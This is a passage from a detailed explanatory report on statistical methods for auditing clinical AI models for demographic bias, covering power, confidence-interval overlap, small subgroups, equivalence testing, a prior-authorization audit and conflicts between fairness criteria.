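Some statistical packages automatically calculate a test's power after the result is known, by assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey show that this "observed power" is only the p-value in another form, so it adds nothing to the interpretation of a non-significant result. In a standard two-sided test, a p-value of 0.77 always corresponds to an observed power of about 6%, and a p-value of 0.05 to about 50%. Observed power can also mislead readers who take high power as reassurance that there is no difference, because the non-significant results with higher observed power have smaller p-values and so provide more evidence of a difference.

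Hoenig and Heisey raise the same objection to a subtler practice, treating the smallest reliably detectable difference as an upper limit on the true one. In their example, a test with 97% power to detect an effect of 4 comes out non-significant, yet the 95% confidence interval still includes 4. The 23-point figure for the Alzheimer's test set is therefore useful for judging the audit's design, and an auditor could have calculated it before seeing any results. The audit's confidence interval is better for judging which gaps remain plausible given the results. It excludes a 20-point gap, for example, although the test had only a 69% chance of detecting one.

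Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculated after a study is not automatically invalid, and that critics often explain the problem poorly. The timing matters less than where the assumed difference comes from. For example, an auditor might calculate from a finished study's sample size that it had a 23% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. That is useful to know about the study, provided the ten points come from a clinical judgement and not from the study's result.

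*Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* tests a model that estimates patients' pain, and found no significant differences between demographic groups. But the power for its smallest groups, which had 16 to 36 patients, was only 58% to 65% at the assumed effect size, and the paper rightly cautions that smaller disparities in those groups remain possible.

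### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Reporting confidence intervals helps only if the reader compares them correctly. In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Bondade (2026) uses data from the same American study as Hou and colleagues to predict which patients will progress to Alzheimer's disease. In the fairness section, Bondade compares both errors and ranking performance, gives intervals for the main results, and warns that several racial groups had fewer than 30 patients. This is more informative than a list of p-values. But Bondade then infers from overlapping intervals that no disparity between groups is statistically significant.

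Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant, so overlap is the wrong criterion for significance. The intervals overlap until the gap between the estimates exceeds the sum of their half-widths. A significant difference requires a smaller gap, because the uncertainties of two independent estimates partly offset each other when combined. If both intervals extend 10 points either side of their estimates, they overlap until the estimates are 20 points apart, but the difference becomes significant at about 14. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a direct test of the difference gives *p* = 0.03.

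Greenland and colleagues also explain when a glance at the intervals is enough. If they don't overlap, the difference is significant. If either interval contains the other group's estimate, it isn't. Anything in between needs a direct calculation, and Bondade's results for men and women include both a clear case and an unclear one:

| | Men | Women | Difference (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of progressing patients missed | 18.6% (12.5 to 25.2) | 15.8% (8.9 to 22.8) | 3 points (−7 to +12) |
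| AUROC | 0.841 (0.803 to 0.877) | 0.884 (0.844 to 0.921) | −0.04 (−0.10 to +0.01) |

The last column is calculated from the published intervals. For missed patients, each interval contains the other group's estimate, so the difference is clearly not significant. But for every hundred men and hundred women who progress, the model may miss up to 12 more men than women. For AUROC, the intervals overlap but neither contains the other estimate, so the overlap alone doesn't show whether the difference is significant. A direct calculation gives *p* of about 0.11. Bondade's statement about significance is correct for gender, but neither result shows that the model performs equally well for men and women.

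The small racial groups are a greater concern. About a third of the study's patients progressed, so a group of fewer than 30 would have about nine patients who progressed, or fewer. If the model missed one more of nine, the share missed would rise by 11 percentage points. The largest gap Bondade reports between demographic groups is 9.2 points, which he compares favourably with a 28-point gap in earlier work. A different decision on one patient in a group this small could change the largest gap considerably.

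### Small and intersecting groups

Some groups are too small for any pattern of decisions to count as significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this the "no-power" zone and calculate where it ends. Suppose that being flagged is a benefit and a model leaves 90% of patients unflagged. Even if no one in a group is flagged, the group needs at least 35 members for its disadvantage to be significant. If each member had the same 90% chance of being unflagged as everyone else, the probability that all 35 would be unflagged is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the cutoff in each direction for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

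The same arithmetic gives about 45 patients for an alert that flags 8% of admissions, as the Korean cardiac-arrest system did. For the Alzheimer's model, which escalates 80%, the number depends on which error the auditor is checking for. The auditor would need at least 17 patients from a group, all of them escalated, to find that the model escalates that group too often and so sends its members for needless lumbar punctures. Three patients would be enough to find too little escalation, but only if the model escalated none of them.

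Combining characteristics quickly produces groups this small. The fairness table has two genders, four racial categories, three levels of education and three APOE4 categories. These make 72 combinations, with fewer than 1.5 test patients each on average. Auditing each characteristic separately may miss a problem affecting, say, Black women with little schooling, but auditing every combination would leave almost no data on most groups.

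A sample that meets the usual guidance on size can still be too small to reliably detect a gap between groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a model of acute kidney injury for which a standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients. A random sample of that size would contain about 370 White patients, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian. If a triage model escalated 80% of such a sample, an audit could reliably detect a difference in escalation rates between White and Black patients only if the difference were about 19 percentage points or more.

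*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a group's gap that sampling variation can't explain. If the confidence interval for the gap includes zero, the score is zero. This keeps chance variation in small groups from looking like bias, but a group too small to test gets the same zero as a large group with equal rates. An audit table should therefore mark such groups as unresolved instead of leaving them out or listing them under "no significant difference". The hospital can then see where it needs to collect more data.

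Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested audits on data whose true disparities were known. They generated artificial patients for 16 medical prediction tasks and compared error rates across 15 social and demographic characteristics. The characteristics with the largest gaps were not always those that most often reached significance (the rank correlation was 0.56). When Roy and colleagues divided each gap by the smallest gap the sample could reliably detect, the correlation rose to 0.78, so significance depended heavily on how many patients each group had. They point out that an audit can find no significant gap because there is no disparity, because the auditor examined the wrong features or because the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in all three cases. Artificial data are well suited to showing how an audit can miss a disparity, but they can't show how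 common disparities are in real hospitals.

### False alarms from many tests and large samples

Significance tests can also produce false alarms, which are significant results where no real difference exists. If an audit runs five independent tests at the 5% level, one for each of as many characteristics as the Alzheimer's fairness table has, and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). With twenty tests, the chance is 64%.

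The simplest way to account for running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the published *p* = 0.02 for APOE4 no longer meets it. Hou and colleagues rely on the contrast between a significant genetic difference and non-significant demographic ones. The table alone is weak evidence of an APOE4 difference, and there are also doubts about which patients it describes. There are still good reasons to expect a difference, since the gene affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease and is one of the model's inputs.

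Correcting for multiple tests sets a stricter significance threshold, which makes real differences harder to detect and the model more likely to pass a bias audit. Detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 70% takes about 430 patients per group at the 0.01 level, instead of 290 at the 0.05 level. An auditor could test more characteristics, apply the correction and report fewer significant differences, and the audit would look more rigorous. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which examines where clinical models disagree about patients, recommends reporting power along with any adjustment for multiple tests. Readers can then see how much the adjustment reduced the audit's ability to detect real differences.

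In very large samples, by contrast, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. If a hospital network's model escalated 80.0% of 100,000 men and 79.5% of 100,000 women, the difference would be significant (*p* = 0.005). Half a percentage point may not matter to anyone's care, and a slight difference in how the hospitals record visits could produce it. An auditor who relied on significance would report a problem in this model, but not in one that escalated 80% of men and 70% of women in an audit of only 100 patients.

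Relying on significance therefore gives model developers an incentive to test few patients, because that is the easiest way to pass. Altman and Bland questioned whether absence of evidence can justify inaction when public health is at stake. Hoenig and Heisey suggested reversing the burden of proof, so that whoever claims a difference is negligible must show that a large one is unlikely. Equivalence tests do this, and they require the auditor to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

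## How to show that groups are treated alike

An equivalence test starts by assuming that two groups differ by too much, and it asks the data to prove otherwise. The null hypothesis of equal rates gives way to a difference at least as large as the tolerance margin, the largest difference that somebody has judged, in advance, too small to matter. If Δ is the true difference and δ is the margin, the two hypotheses are

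H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ and H₁: |Δ| < δ.

The model passes only if the auditor rejects H₀. If the developer tests very few patients, the auditor will usually be unable to reject it, so a small sample no longer helps a model pass.

The margin is necessary because no sample can show that a difference is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that data can only rule out differences large enough to matter, so someone must first decide how large that is.

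### Two one-sided tests

The standard method comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined the method while working at the US Food and Drug Administration. It splits the null hypothesis in two. One test asks whether the difference is reliably above −δ, and the other whether it is reliably below +δ. For an observed difference *d* with standard error SE, a large-sample version calculates

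*z*₁ = (*d* + δ) ÷ SE and *z*₂ = (δ − *d*) ÷ SE.

The groups count as equivalent at the 5% level if both values exceed 1.645.

Suppose a model escalates 80% of 2,000 men and 79% of 2,000 women, and the margin is 5 percentage points. The difference is 1 point and its standard error is 1.28 points, so *z*₁ is 6 ÷ 1.28 = 4.7 and *z*₂ is 4 ÷ 1.28 = 3.1. Both exceed 1.645, so the auditor can conclude that the escalation rates differ by less than 5 points.

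A 90% confidence interval for the difference between groups gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests and takes less work. The model passes if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The chance of wrongly passing a model is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

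Before the two one-sided tests became common, drug companies often ran an ordinary test for a difference and accepted a non-significant result as proof of equivalence, provided the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann showed that a study can fail under this rule because it is more precise. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The result passes if the standard error is 6 but fails if it is 2, because the smaller standard error makes the difference significant. The two one-sided tests give the opposite result in each case.

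*An unbiased test for the bioequivalence problem* (Brown, Hwang and Munk, 1997) presents tests that are more likely to detect equivalence at the same error rate. Lakens considers the gain in power too small to justify the extra complexity.

### Alike, different or inconclusive

With a margin of 5 points, an audit can end in three ways:

| Patients per group | Escalation rates | Difference (90% interval) | Verdict |
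|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80% and 79% | 1 point (−1.1 to 3.1) | Alike |
| 2,000 | 80% and 70% | 10 points (7.8 to 12.2) | Different |
| 100 | 80% and 79% | 1 point (−8.4 to 10.4) | Inconclusive |

The first and last rows have the same escalation rates, but only the larger audit can rule out a gap of 5 points. An interval from 3 to 8 points would also be inconclusive because, although it excludes zero, it includes differences both smaller and larger than the 5-point margin.

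A statistically significant difference can still be small enough for the groups to count as alike. In the hospital network described earlier, the escalation rates are 80.0% and 79.5%, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 0.8 points. The rates almost certainly differ, but the whole interval is within a 5-point margin.

The gender comparison in Hou and colleagues' Alzheimer's audit is inconclusive. If the fairness table describes the 100 test patients, the 90% interval for the gender difference runs from about 11 points higher for men to 15 points higher for women. An auditor could then conclude that men and women are treated alike only by accepting a margin of more than 15 points.

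Medical researchers use both approaches. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* tested whether a model's accuracy was equivalent, within a margin of 2 percentage points, across self-reported racial groups. *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, on eligibility for lung cancer screening, tested for a difference between Black and White participants and considered eligibility fair if it found none.

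Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, call the three verdicts "pass", "fail" and "insufficient information", and stress that the last is not a pass. They argue that the firm should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system. A regulator about to fine a firm may need the opposite rule. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, presume that a disparity is within the margin until the data show otherwise, which limits false accusations. Under that presumption, though, failing to find a violation doesn't show that the model stays within the margin.

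### The prior-authorization audit

Before paying for certain treatments, American health insurers check that the request meets their medical guidelines, a process called prior authorization. Anterior sells a system that reads the patient's records, partly with large language models, and either recommends approval or escalates the case to a human reviewer. It never recommends denial, but an unnecessary escalation can delay a patient's care.

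Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), three Anterior employees, tested the company's product for bias in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. They used 7,166 cases covering 27 guidelines. Nurses had reviewed each case from the same documents and decided whether to approve or escalate it, and the audit counted any disagreement with the nurse as an error by the system. The system made 433 errors (6.0%). It approved 230 cases that the nurse would have escalated and escalated 203 that the nurse would have approved. Selvaraj and colleagues compared groups by error rate rather than approval rate because the guidelines themselves can treat groups differently for medical reasons.

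They set the margin at 5 percentage points in advance and used 95% intervals, which are stricter than the usual 90%:

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | Difference in points (95% interval) | Power to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.74 to 0.65) | 1.00 |
| Aged 22–50, 51 and over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.69 to 0.71) | 1.00 |
| Low, high socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | 0.1 (−2.55 to 2.83) | 0.88 |
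| Non-White, White | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.82 to 3.68) | 0.51 |

The number of cases falls sharply in the last two rows because the demographic details came from the patients' paperwork, and only about 13% of cases had a usable record of race. Selvaraj and colleagues inferred socioeconomic status from the type of insurance, counting commercial and employer plans as high and Medicaid and marketplace plans as low.

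All four intervals in the table fit inside the margin, but the mix of guidelines could distort them. If non-White patients' requests fell mostly under guidelines that the system handles well, their overall error rate could look normal even if the system did worse on their cases than on White patients' cases under the same guideline. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts errors from the patient's group, the guideline and one other characteristic. They used it to estimate the average error rate across the same cases twice, first as if every patient belonged to one group and then as if every patient belonged to the other. The adjusted difference is the difference between these two rates. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to get its interval.

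After adjustment, the intervals for sex, age and socioeconomic status still fitted, and none extended much beyond 3 points from zero. Those for race did not fit:

| Adjusted for guideline and | Difference by race in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.28 (−4.72 to 5.50) |
| Age | 0.11 (−5.01 to 5.69) |
| Socioeconomic status | −0.14 (−5.79 to 4.67) |

Selvaraj and colleagues call the evidence on race inconclusive. The result for socioeconomic status is also less secure than it appears in the main analysis, because that analysis kept patients of unknown race as a separate category. When they excluded those patients and adjusted for guideline and race, the interval for socioeconomic status widened to between −8.40 and 12.65.

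### Why the evidence on race points both ways

The unadjusted interval for race falls within the margin, but the comparison does not meet the audit's other requirement, a power of at least 0.80 to detect a 5-point difference. Both can be true because the interval depends partly on what the audit found, while power depends on the audit's design. This interval extends about 4.25 points either side of the estimate, so it fits inside the margin only if the estimate is within 0.75 points of zero, as this one was (−0.6). Even if the system's error rates were the same in both groups, an audit this size would produce an estimate in that range only about a quarter of the time.

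Low power makes a pass unlikely, but a pass is still valid. If the true difference were 5 points, the 95% interval would fit inside the margin at most 2.5% of the time. By Schuirmann's reasoning, the conclusion should rest on the interval, regardless of the power of an ordinary test for a difference.

A better reason to doubt the unadjusted result is that the pass depended on one or two cases. The published rates imply 11 errors among 164 non-White patients. With 10 errors, the interval would have reached −5.3, and with 13 it would have reached 5.2. The approximation behind such intervals is also less reliable with so few errors.

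The adjusted result could easily change in the other direction. At the usual 90% level, all three adjusted intervals for race would just fit inside the margin, assuming the estimates are roughly normally distributed. But among patients with complete records, the 95% interval adjusted for guideline and socioeconomic status ran from −12.70 to 4.18, which would not fit at either level. It is therefore fair to call the adjusted result inconclusive.

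Even the clear results show only that the system agrees with the nurses about equally often in each group. If the nurses escalated one group's requests too readily and the system did the same, the audit would count those escalations as correct. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may be biased or inconsistent. If a second nurse reviewed a sample of the cases, this would show how much of the 6% error rate reflects ordinary disagreement between people, but it could miss a bias that both nurses share.

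### Who sets the margin

Schuirmann wrote that the margin should be specified by experts in medicine and pharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" In the Anterior audit, the vendor chose it. Selvaraj and colleagues describe 5 percentage points as the smallest difference considered material in prior authorization, but they don't derive it from any harm to patients. Under this margin, a system with an overall error rate of 6% would pass even if it made errors in 6% of one group's cases and 10.9% of another's.

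A margin can also be a ratio. Watson and colleagues illustrate equivalence tests with a range of 0.80 to 1.25, based on the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidance. By that standard, even the Anterior audit's comparison of men and women would be inconclusive, because the published figures give a 90% interval of about 0.78 to 1.08 for the ratio of women's error rate to men's.

But ratios are not always stricter. Watson and colleagues describe a model that detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another. The ratio is exactly 0.80, at the edge of the range, but they consider missing 19 more cancers per hundred likely to be unacceptable. They suggest that clinicians should reason from such counts. If 5 fewer detected cancers per hundred is the most anyone would accept, the lower limit for the ratio should be about 0.95. They also point out that the four-fifths rule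 was meant only as a possible reason to start an investigation.

Huang and Hooker's study of car insurance shows how much the choice of margin matters. They analysed premiums quoted by 34 Illinois insurers for one standard driver and adjusted for local risk. At the insurer with the smallest gap, premiums were about 9% higher in areas where most residents were not White. That gap is well within the four-fifths range, but it failed the 5% margin that Huang and Hooker also applied, which came from a draft Colorado regulation.

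Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. In a bias audit, this rule would let a developer with little data choose a wide margin. For the 58 men and 42 women in the Alzheimer's test set, the margin would be about 24 points. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the margin, or at least approve it, before anyone sees the results.

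### Missed and needless escalations

The Anterior audit applies one margin to a combined error rate, which can hide differences in the type of error each group experiences. Suppose the system wrongly approves 5% of one group's cases and needlessly escalates 1%, and the figures for another group are 1% and 5%. Both groups have an error rate of 6%, but patients in the second group face far more needless delays. Across all patients, the system wrongly approved 230 of the 4,062 cases that nurses escalated (5.7%) and needlessly escalated 203 of the 3,104 that nurses approved (6.5%). Selvaraj and colleagues don't report these two rates for each demographic group.

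Missed cases and needless escalations rarely do equal harm, so they seldom deserve the same margin. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, and Roy and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in giving antibiotics for septic shock to a drop in survival of roughly 7.6%. A false alarm leads to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics, and it makes staff more likely to ignore the next alert. For sepsis, Roy and colleagues would prioritize differences in missed cases, compared at a fixed rate of alarms. For a model that selects patients for an invasive test, the margin for needless escalations may need to be just as tight.

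An auditor who requires a model to pass on both errors doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because each additional requirement only makes passing harder. But the auditor does need a larger sample, especially if the margins are narrow. If both groups have a true rate of 80%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 270 patients per group with a margin of 10 points, 1,100 with a margin of 5 and 6,900 with a margin of 2. If the true rates are 80% and 78%, a 5-point margin requires about 2,300 per group.

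For missed cases, the total sample needed also depends on how common the condition is. Watson and colleagues use the four-fifths range to calculate how many patients are needed to show that a model detects a condition equally well in two groups. If the model detects 75% of cases and a quarter of patients belong to the disadvantaged group, the total is about 1,200 when a quarter of patients have the condition and 30,700 when 1% do.

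### Groups that are too small to pass

Small groups may never pass an equivalence test, however fair the model is. With an escalation rate of 80% and a margin of 5 points, a group of fewer than about 174 patients cannot pass even if its observed rate matches everyone else's. A hospital that serves few Native American patients might therefore never be able to show that its model treats them like other patients. Auditors may respond by merging small groups, as Selvaraj and colleagues did with all non-White patients, but a merged group can pass even if the model works poorly for some of the people in it.

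A hospital doesn't have to reject a model because the result is inconclusive. Huang and Hooker recommend collecting more data or following a procedure agreed in advance. For instance, staff might review the model's decisions for that group in the meantime. Tang and colleagues also offer screening tests that accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations near the margin. These tests can give an earlier warning that a small group is being treated differently, but they can't show that it is treated alike.

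Pooling data across hospitals can make a pass possible. Lakens describes how to do this with a meta-analysis, which averages the hospitals' differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The test is whether the 90% interval for that average lies inside the margin. Suppose ten hospitals each have 1,200 patients, including 60 from a small group. With a 5-point margin, no hospital could reach a pass for that group on its own. Together, they have about an 80% chance if the true rates are equal. The hospitals need to use the same model and threshold, and they should report their separate results as well, because a good average can hide one hospital where the group fares badly.

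Another option is to borrow strength, which means using data on other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × the group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × the overall rate.

The weight *w* is small when the group's own rate is imprecise or when rates vary little between groups. Suppose a model misses 8% of all patients in need but 4 of the 20 in one group. If true rates typically vary between groups by about 3 percentage points, *w* is about 0.2, and the group's estimated rate falls from 20% to about 10%.

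In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) found that three methods of this kind gave substantially more accurate estimates than calculating each group's performance separately. Of the three, only structured regression already has well-developed methods for calculating the confidence intervals that an equivalence test needs.

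Borrowing makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. If the model in the example actually misses 20% of the small group, the estimate of 10% hides most of the problem. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which concerns educational assessments, found that heavy borrowing increased the error for very small groups when they differed from the group that supplied the data. An audit that uses borrowing should therefore also report the rate calculated from each group's data alone.

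*Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) applied data borrowing to a model that helped an American health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. The researchers' earlier analysis had combined everyone who was neither White nor Black. The new method estimated separate rates of missed cases for five racial and ethnic groups, partly by assuming that knowing a patient's group adds nothing to predicting their risk from the medical record. This made the estimate for Black patients much more precise. The method could also use records from 8,449 other patients to predict group membership, but it gave them almost no weight because they hardly improved the predictions.

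The smallest group, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, made up 1.5% of the 3,649 patients, or about 55 people. The conventional method estimated that the model missed all of this group's patients in need, and it could not produce a confidence interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0 to 100%.

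## Equal escalation rates and equal care for equal need

Even if an auditor could show that a model escalates two groups at exactly the same rate, which is more than an equivalence test can show, the model could still miss far more patients in need in one group. This could happen because that group has a higher base rate, meaning a larger share of its patients are in need, or because the model is worse at recognizing need in that group.

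### Three models for the same patients

Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A, 200 patients need escalation, and in group B, 400 do. The table shows how three different models might handle them, with the figure for group A first in each cell:

| | Equal-rates model | Equal-errors model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients escalated | 300 and 300 | 240 and 380 | 200 and 600 |
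| Patients in need who are escalated | 160 and 220 | 160 and 320 | 120 and 360 |
| Patients in need who are missed | 40 and 180 | 40 and 80 | 80 and 40 |
| Share of those in need who are missed | 20% and 45% | 20% and 20% | 40% and 10% |
| Share of those not in need who are escalated | 18% and 13% | 10% and 10% | 10% and 40% |
| Share of escalated patients who are in need | 53% and 73% | 67% and 84% | 60% and 60% |
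| Share of non-escalated patients who are in need | 6% and 26% | 5% and 13% | 10% and 10% |

The equal-rates model achieves statistical parity, and a contingency test on its decisions gives *p* = 1. The 90% confidence interval for the difference in escalation rates runs from −3.4 to 3.4 points, so the model would also pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Yet it fails to escalate 40 patients in need from group A and 180 from group B.

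The equal-errors model achieves error-rate parity, catching 80% of the patients in need in each group and needlessly escalating 10% of the others. Because group B has more patients in need, the model escalates 38% of group B and 24% of group A. The contingency test gives χ² = 45.8 and a *p* far below 0.001, so an auditor who relied on this test would object to this model and approve the one that misses 180 patients in group B.

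The calibrated model gives every patient a risk score of either 60% or 10% and escalates those with 60%. The scores are accurate in both groups, as calibration within groups requires, so a nurse can act on a score without knowing the patient's group. But the model misses 40% of the patients in need in group A and 10% in group B, because most of group A's patients have the low score and a tenth of those low-scoring patients are in need.

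The criteria can also give different results for a real model. *A Generalized Responsible AI Framework for Trustworthy Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports three fairness scores for one Alzheimer's model, where zero means perfect equality. The gap is 0.074 for the rate of positive predictions, 0.028 for the share of true cases caught, and 0.124 for a measure that also covers false alarms. An audit that reported only the share of cases caught would make the model look much fairer than one that included false alarms.

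### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when reoffending rates differ, a rating that is equally reliable for both groups must produce unequal errors.

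The proof is one equation. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the share of escalated patients who are in need, and FNR the share of patients in need whom the model misses. The share of patients not in need whom the model escalates, FPR, is then

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR).

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 0.25 for group A and 0.67 for group B. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of escalated patients are in need and the model misses 20% of patients in need. The model must then escalate 13% of patients who are not in need in group A and 36% in group B. Retraining the model can't change this, because the equation follows from how the quantities are defined.

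Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score among patients in need is the same in both groups, and so is the average score among patients not in need. A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate of need or the score predicts need perfectly.

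The reason takes a few lines. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its patients who are in need. Let *y* be the average score of patients in need and *x* the average score of the others. Then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to

*x* ÷ (1 − *y*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be too. The exception is a perfect score, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the left side is undefined.

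Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. These results hold however the scores are produced, so they also apply to risk estimates that doctors make by judgement.

Statistical parity conflicts with error-rate parity for a similar reason. A group's escalation rate is

*p* × (share of those in need who are escalated) + (1 − *p*) × (share of the others who are escalated).

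Two shares matter here: the share of patients in need whom the model escalates, and the share of patients not in need whom it escalates. If each share is the same in two groups with different base rates of need, the groups' overall escalation rates can match only if the two shares are equal. The model would then escalate patients in need no more often than other patients.

A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of inequality it can accept. Roy and colleagues' audit tool measures all three criteria and leaves that decision to the hospital.

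### Why the best possible model can make unequal errors

Error rates are more informative than escalation rates because they take need into account, but a gap in error rates does not prove bias either. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even with unlimited, representative data, a predictor that makes the best possible use of the information it receives will generally perform unequally when groups differ.

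The calibrated model in the table shows how this happens. Suppose the medical record can only sort patients into two risk levels, 60% and 10%. The model then treats patients with the same risk alike. It misses a larger share of the patients in need in group A only because 800 of that group's patients are at the low level, compared with 400 in group B. To make those shares equal, it would have to escalate some patients with a 10% risk in group A but not in group B, or leave some patients with a 60% risk in group B without the test.

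Overall accuracy is even more sensitive to base rates. In a group where 8% of patients have a condition, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 92% of the time. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to find groups for which a clinical model performed poorly. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across those groups, but the share of patients with the condition ranged from 0.08 to 0.61, which may explain part of the spread. Among groups defined by recorded characteristics, Black patients had the largest disparity. The share of their true cases that the model caught was 13 percentage points above average, but its accuracy for them was 3 points below average.

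Pfohl and colleagues suggest using controlled comparisons to find out how much of a gap the mix of patients explains. The auditor weights the patients in the whole population to resemble the group in characteristics such as age and illness. If the model performs as well in the group as in the weighted population, the difference in mix accounts for the gap.

The auditor should choose what to balance based on why the groups differ. If patients with the same age and illnesses have the same risk in every group, balancing age and illnesses is enough. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, the auditor should compare patients with the same outcome, as an ordinary comparison of error rates does. Pfohl and colleagues show that even then, equal error rates are guaranteed only for a model that does not use group membership, so the guarantee does not cover the Alzheimer's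 Triage Model, which uses gender and race. If the disease looks different in each group, neither kind of balancing will generally explain the gap.

The method can also make a bad model look fair. Suppose a model doesn't use group membership and predicts poorly for patients with diabetes because its developers had little data on them. If diabetes is more common in one group, the model makes more errors for that group, but the gap disappears once the auditor balances the groups on diabetes. Pfohl and colleagues warn that an auditor can't use the comparison to tell this failure from errors that even the best model would make. They recommend reporting controlled and ordinary comparisons together and stating the causal assumptions.

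### Dementia models since 2023

Yuan, Linn and Hubbard (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness of Machine Learning Models for Alzheimer Disease Progression*, made an early comparison of errors in the kind of prediction that Hou and colleagues' framework makes. They used data on 1,730 participants in the same American study to test three types of model. Among participants who went from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease, the models identified a smaller share of Hispanic than of non-Hispanic participants, with a gap of 24 percentage points for the best of the three models and 48 for the worst. The share was 12 to 28 points lower for Black participants than for White participants. Differences between men and women were small, at 2 to 5 points.

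The models also gave Hispanic participants with mild cognitive impairment a higher average probability of progression, by 10 to 17 points, even though they missed more of the Hispanic participants who developed Alzheimer's disease. Someone who looked only at the predictions might have concluded that the models were especially good at detecting the disease in this group.

These gaps are estimated from very few people. Of the 313 participants who progressed, 10 were Hispanic, 7 were Black and 6 were Asian. Yuan and colleagues averaged their results over ten test sets, each with about one Hispanic participant who progressed. One of the gaps between Black and White participants was 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 51.6 points across the test sets. They ran no significance tests, partly because they expected low power, and they caution against firm conclusions about the smaller groups.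 Their study is a good reason to look for such gaps in larger samples, but it doesn't establish how large the gaps are.

*Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026) covers an easier task, distinguishing people with dementia from healthy people by their brain scans. From data on 9,007 people, Ho and colleagues built a sample of 852 with equal numbers of non-Hispanic White, Black and Hispanic participants. Half of each group had dementia, and the groups were similar in age and sex. Even a model trained on all three groups missed dementia more often in Black participants (by 16 percentage points) and Hispanic participants (by 13 percentage points) than in White participants.

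Unequal base rates can't explain these gaps, because the base rate was 50% in every group. Milder disease is also unlikely to explain them, because in the larger cohort the sample came from, Black and Hispanic patients with dementia scored lower on average than White patients on the MMSE, a short memory test (about 18 against 21). Ho and colleagues found that the brain regions that mattered most to the models differed between groups, which suggests that the same signs may not be equally informative in every group.

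Their method, RegAlign, narrowed the gaps by adapting the model with a small number of labeled scans from an under-represented group. It reduced the share of dementia cases the model missed from 30% to 15% in Black participants and from 26% to 11% in Hispanic participants, while accuracy for White participants stayed about the same.

### Errors among patients who are not escalated

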